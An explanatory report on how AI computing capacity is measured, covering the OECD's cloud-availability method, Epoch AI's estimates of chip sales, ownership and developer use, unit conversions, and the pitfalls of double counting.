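The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has since adopted the method. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, the method is cheap and transparent, but its results shouldn't be used as a definitive measure of a country's success. A country may reasonably prefer to build a supercomputer or rent abroad.

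The OECD now collects the data automatically by querying the clouds' programming interfaces on a regular schedule. This helps it keep up with catalogues that change often, though each snapshot can still lag behind. The OECD counts availability zones, the smallest locations within a region that a customer can choose, and sorts them into tiers by their best chip. The data also cover TPUs, Trainium and chips from AMD, Intel and Tencent. The V100, which defined the Compute South, is now in the second tier, fit for running models and fine-tuning them (adjusting a finished model with a little more training) but not for training new ones.

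The new version also has weaknesses. Its top tier includes both the A100, from 2020, and the B300, so a zone can qualify with chips several generations old. One chip, the third-generation TPU, appears in two tiers. The OECD also reports the share of each country's zones in each tier, which can mislead. A country whose only zone offers the A100 has 100% of its zones in the top tier, while a country with 40 zones, half of them offering the B300, has 50%.

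The automated count covers seven clouds: Google, Azure, AWS, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. It omits Huawei, Hetzner and OVHcloud, which were in the 2025 paper, so a country's total could fall just because the list of clouds changed. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. That would include a neocloud for the first time, but the interfaces would still not show how many chips any provider has.

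## Estimating who owns and who uses AI chips

Epoch AI estimates the chip numbers that cloud catalogues leave out, working mainly from the accounts of the companies that make and buy the chips. Its January 2026 dataset covers how many AI chips each maker has sold, its April dataset divides those chips among their owners, and its September dataset estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers use. The later datasets draw on the earlier ones, so an error in the sales estimates can carry over into the estimates of ownership and use.

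### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's data-centre revenue, excluding networking equipment and a few per cent for software and cloud services. It uses Nvidia's remarks to investors to split the rest among chip generations. It then divides each generation's revenue by an average price, which it estimates from press reports and analysts.

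In the year to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing products. If 97% of that was hardware, and 80% of the hardware revenue came from the H100 and H200, Nvidia sold about $79 billion of those two chips. At $28,200 each, Epoch AI's central price estimate for 2024, that makes about 2.8 million GPUs. Epoch AI's price range of $25,000 to $32,000 gives 2.5 to 3.2 million.

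Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures Jensen Huang gave in late 2025, when he said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The totals differ by about 2%, but the model underestimated computing power by about 7% because it had too few Blackwells, which are about two and a half times as powerful as the older chips. Huang's slide could also mislead, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU separately and so listed 6 million.

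Epoch AI's TPU estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue, because Google buys the chips through Broadcom. It estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025. Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates the manufacturing cost and adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price, a chip that costs $4,800 to make sells for $12,000, which is Epoch AI's median price for Ironwood.

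Estimates of chip numbers can be far off when companies don't disclose them. Epoch AI had inferred about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from satellite images and other evidence about Amazon's Project Rainier data centres. After Amazon disclosed 1.4 million, Epoch AI (2026) cut its figure to match. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36%, mostly because experts had corrected its assumptions about when Broadcom switched to newer models.

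By January 2026, chipmakers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Running them all would require more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

Nvidia sometimes tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. It put the share from "large cloud service providers" at about 50% for most of 2025, and the share from "hyperscalers" at slightly over 50% for the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that these shares include chips that reach the customer through a server maker.

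These similar figures cover different companies. Meta has no cloud business, so Epoch AI assumes the cloud figure leaves it out and the hyperscaler figure includes it. With Meta added, the 2025 share would have been about 60%. The hyperscalers' share therefore fell by several points in the winter, although Nvidia's headline number hardly changed.

Analysts' estimates help split the total by company. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Alphabet. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024, more than twice as many as any other hyperscaler. Epoch AI combined these estimates, converted them into shares of data-centre revenue, and adjusted them for 2025 to fit Nvidia's disclosures.

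| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | About 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from 11% to 13% after comparing it with Meta's capital spending. At 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, even though Meta was spending more on AI. At 13% of roughly $200 billion in sales, Meta would have paid Nvidia about $26 billion, a plausible 36% of its $72 billion in capital spending.

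The check works for Meta and Microsoft because they rely mostly on Nvidia. It is of little use for Google, which also spends heavily on TPUs, or for Amazon, which also builds warehouses.

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* is their discount, the number of chips they get per dollar, compared with the market average, is:

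*(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)*

If hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10% discount, the average buyer pays 95% of full price and hyperscalers pay 90%, so they get about 6% more chips (0.95 ÷ 0.90) than their share of spending suggests. SemiAnalysis estimates the discount at 5–10%, and Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6% to account for it.

For CoreWeave, Epoch AI instead estimates the number of GPUs from the data-centre power the company discloses. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of power, or about 1,470 watts for each GPU and its share of the server and network. In 2025 it disclosed only its power, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divided the increase by the power that each of Nvidia's chips on sale at the time required, and estimated that CoreWeave had 497,000 GPUs in operation, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. At typical rents, that many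 GPUs would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

### Nvidia's latest customer figures

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products. Hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of them, or 56%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion.

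Sales to hyperscale customers had grown 71% in a year, and sales to the other group 195%. Working backwards, hyperscale customers accounted for about 69% of the total a year earlier. Yet for the quarter after that, Nvidia put hyperscalers at just over 50% and said that their purchases had increased. These claims can't all be true of the same group of companies, so Nvidia has almost certainly widened its definition. The new figures do show smaller buyers catching up quickly, but they can't be used to extend the older series.

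Nvidia's regulatory filings also list its largest direct customers without naming them. These are often server makers such as Foxconn, which pass the chips on, so the list is a poor guide to who owns the chips.

Nvidia disclosed in its latest annual report that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but didn't give the amount. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that the company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

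### Five companies with 71% of the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They own around 60% of the computing power in Nvidia's chips, but their share of the total is higher because the dataset credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon.

Google owned about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting chips they rented abroad or smuggled in. Epoch AI separately estimates that Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

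The 71% share is sensitive to small errors in the world total. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other". The mistake had inflated the world total by about 5%, enough to turn a share of 71% into 68%, and may explain most of the difference between the two estimates.

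### What five developers use

Epoch AI counts a rented chip under the cloud that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership data. The September dataset estimates the computing power each developer had available in December 2025 for research, training and running its models.

| Developer | H100e, median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Electrical power that OpenAI disclosed |
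| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Electrical power, as estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | The size of its data centres |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, although its main figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but press reports put its spending on cloud computing at only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference between the two ratios, or the memo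 could be wrong.

Google owns far more than its AI lab uses. Of its 5 million H100e, Epoch AI estimates that about 69% was installed and running, or 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models take 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

*3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e*

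Epoch AI's own median is 1.58 million. Outside customers of Google Cloud, including Anthropic, would then have had about 1.1 million H100e, the 65% of the cloud half that DeepMind didn't use. CoreWeave owned about a sixth as much computing power as Google, but it had 781,000 H100e in operation and could rent out about 70% as much as Google did to outside customers. Ranking companies by ownership therefore exaggerates Google's lead as a supplier. But the DeepMind percentages are mostly guesswork, and DeepMind's share of the cloud half could plausibly be anything from 20% to 60%.

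Chips can also change users without changing owners. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, about 280,000 H100e moved from SpaceXAI's usage total to Anthropic's, while SpaceX still owned the machines.

How developers sell their models also affects the comparison. Anthropic pays for the computing when AWS or Google Cloud runs Claude for a business customer, so Epoch AI counts those chips as Anthropic's. Microsoft pays when it runs OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter, to about 2.2 million.

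### Why sales of TPUs upset the method

Until 2026, every TPU that Broadcom supplied could be counted as Google's. Then Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Ironwood chips, and Broadcom planned to supply it with one gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the TPUs that analysts expect for the year. Counting these chips as Google's would overstate what Google owns by about 1.4 million H100e.

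Broadcom's TPU revenue no longer measures Google's purchases alone, and adding Google's new revenue from selling TPU systems would count some chips more than once. Google buys a chip from Broadcom before selling it on, so both companies receive revenue from the same chip. For example, if Google pays $12,000 for a chip and charges $25,000 for that chip's share of an installed system, adding the two amounts and dividing by $12,000 would count one chip as about three.

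Ownership is also harder to assign. Epoch AI treats the company that controls the chips as their owner, even if outside investors own part of them. It credits ordinary cloud rentals to the cloud provider, but the TPUs that Anthropic leases from investment firms' special-purpose companies are not ordinary cloud rentals, and they are not clearly Anthropic's property either. Amazon will create the same difficulty if it starts selling Trainium in late 2027.

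### Dollars, gigawatts and chips

Companies announce deals in whichever unit they like, so readers often have to convert. OpenAI's figures give a starting point:

*1.74 million H100e ÷ 1.9 gigawatts ≈ 0.92 million H100e per gigawatt*

Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI runs from 0.66 to 1.15 million. CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025 also works out at 0.92 million, which makes sense because both companies had a mix of H100-generation and Blackwell GPUs. But the ratio depends on that mix. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power.

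| Chip | Power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,450 watts | 1 | 0.69 million |
| Trainium2 | 870 watts | 0.66 | 0.75 million |
| GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.5 | 1.2 million |
| Ironwood (TPU) | 1,700 watts | 2.3 | 1.4 million |

Using OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electrical power would understate the computing power of a site full of GB200s by about a quarter and overstate that of a Trainium2 site by about a fifth. Vera Rubin will raise the ratio again unless its electrical power needs grow as fast as its speed.

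An H100e is a rough measure because chips also differ in memory and software, which can matter more than peak speed when a company runs a finished model. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

A capacity figure in gigawatts can also cover either the IT equipment alone or the whole site. Epoch AI counts IT power, which is the power that servers and network equipment draw. The whole site, including cooling, may need 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI sees about a 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts referred to whole sites, in which case OpenAI would have had little more than 1 million H100e.

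Converting a contract's dollar value into a number of chips requires a price per chip-hour and the contract's length. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. That would rent about 196,000 H100e around the clock at $1.34 per H100e-hour, Epoch AI's median for large contracts of this kind, or about 131,000 at $2.

A signed contract may also take months to turn into working chips. CoreWeave had about $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta therefore paid at most about $200 million that quarter, roughly a third of its contract's full rate.

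Press reports sometimes give a dollar figure and a chip count that don't match. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI would expect that many chips to cost about $20 billion, at less than $50,000 each including networking. The $40 billion may also have covered a later expansion or equipment other than chips.

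A figure stated as "up to" is a maximum. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion, for example, but either side can end it years before it reaches that total. Adding that figure to a minimum payment, such as the $110 billion that Anthropic owes Amazon in any case, gives neither the most nor the least that Anthropic might pay.

### One GPU in several sets of books

Suppose, using illustrative prices, that Nvidia sells a GPU to a neocloud for $40,000. The neocloud rents it to a hyperscaler for five years at $3 an hour, and the hyperscaler rents it to an AI developer at $3.50. Five years is 43,800 hours, so the two contracts are worth $131,400 and $153,300.

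| Where the GPU appears | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | $40,000 |
| The neocloud's backlog | $131,400 |
| The hyperscaler's lease commitments | $131,400 |
| The hyperscaler's backlog | $153,300 |
| The developer's purchase commitments | $153,300 |
| Sum of all five | $609,400 |

Each company has reported its position correctly, but the amounts add up to about four times what the developer will pay. The developer's $153,300 is the only new money. The hyperscaler keeps $21,900 of it and passes the rest to the neocloud, which uses part of that to pay for the chip. If Nvidia also guaranteed the neocloud's rent, it would report a possible liability for the same GPU.

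Epoch AI counts the same GPU once in each dataset, as sold by Nvidia, owned by the neocloud and used by the developer. The hyperscaler does not own the GPU in this example, though it might well include it when describing the size of its cloud.

### Which figures can be added together

Sales by different chip makers can be added in H100e, as long as no TPU is counted under both Broadcom and Google. Owners' shares can also be added, and so can the five developers' use, which totals about 6.1 million H100e, or roughly 30% of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025. The developers' share of running chips would be higher, because the sales figures include chips still in transit or waiting for installation.

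Adding owners' and users' chip totals together counts most chips twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by counting Nvidia GPUs only under the company that owns or operates them, not under its tenants. It also separates installed chips from those that companies are still installing or have only announced.

A cloud's past revenue can be added to its backlog, because income leaves the backlog as the cloud earns it. Two clouds' backlogs can be added only if neither is renting from the other. AIStockWire's total of $1.57 trillion includes both Microsoft's purchases from other clouds and OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft, so it counts the same chips twice if Microsoft uses some of that rented capacity to serve OpenAI.

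Estimates should count companies' commitments to suppliers separately from customers' orders. Nvidia's commitments for memory, manufacturing and other supplies reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. These cover supplies for chips that Nvidia has yet to sell, so adding them to its customers' orders would count both a chip's production cost and its sale price.

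### What the companies keep to themselves

Hyperscalers publish their capital spending but not how much of it they spend on AI chips. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys or what share DeepMind gets, and Amazon had given no number for Trainium3 when Epoch AI built its model. Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published its total power over several years. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how often the chips stand idle or which countries they are in.

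Epoch AI's estimates of about 1.1 million H100e for Google Cloud's outside customers and 781,000 for CoreWeave include capacity those companies had already promised to others, so a customer looking for GPUs can't tell from them how many are free.
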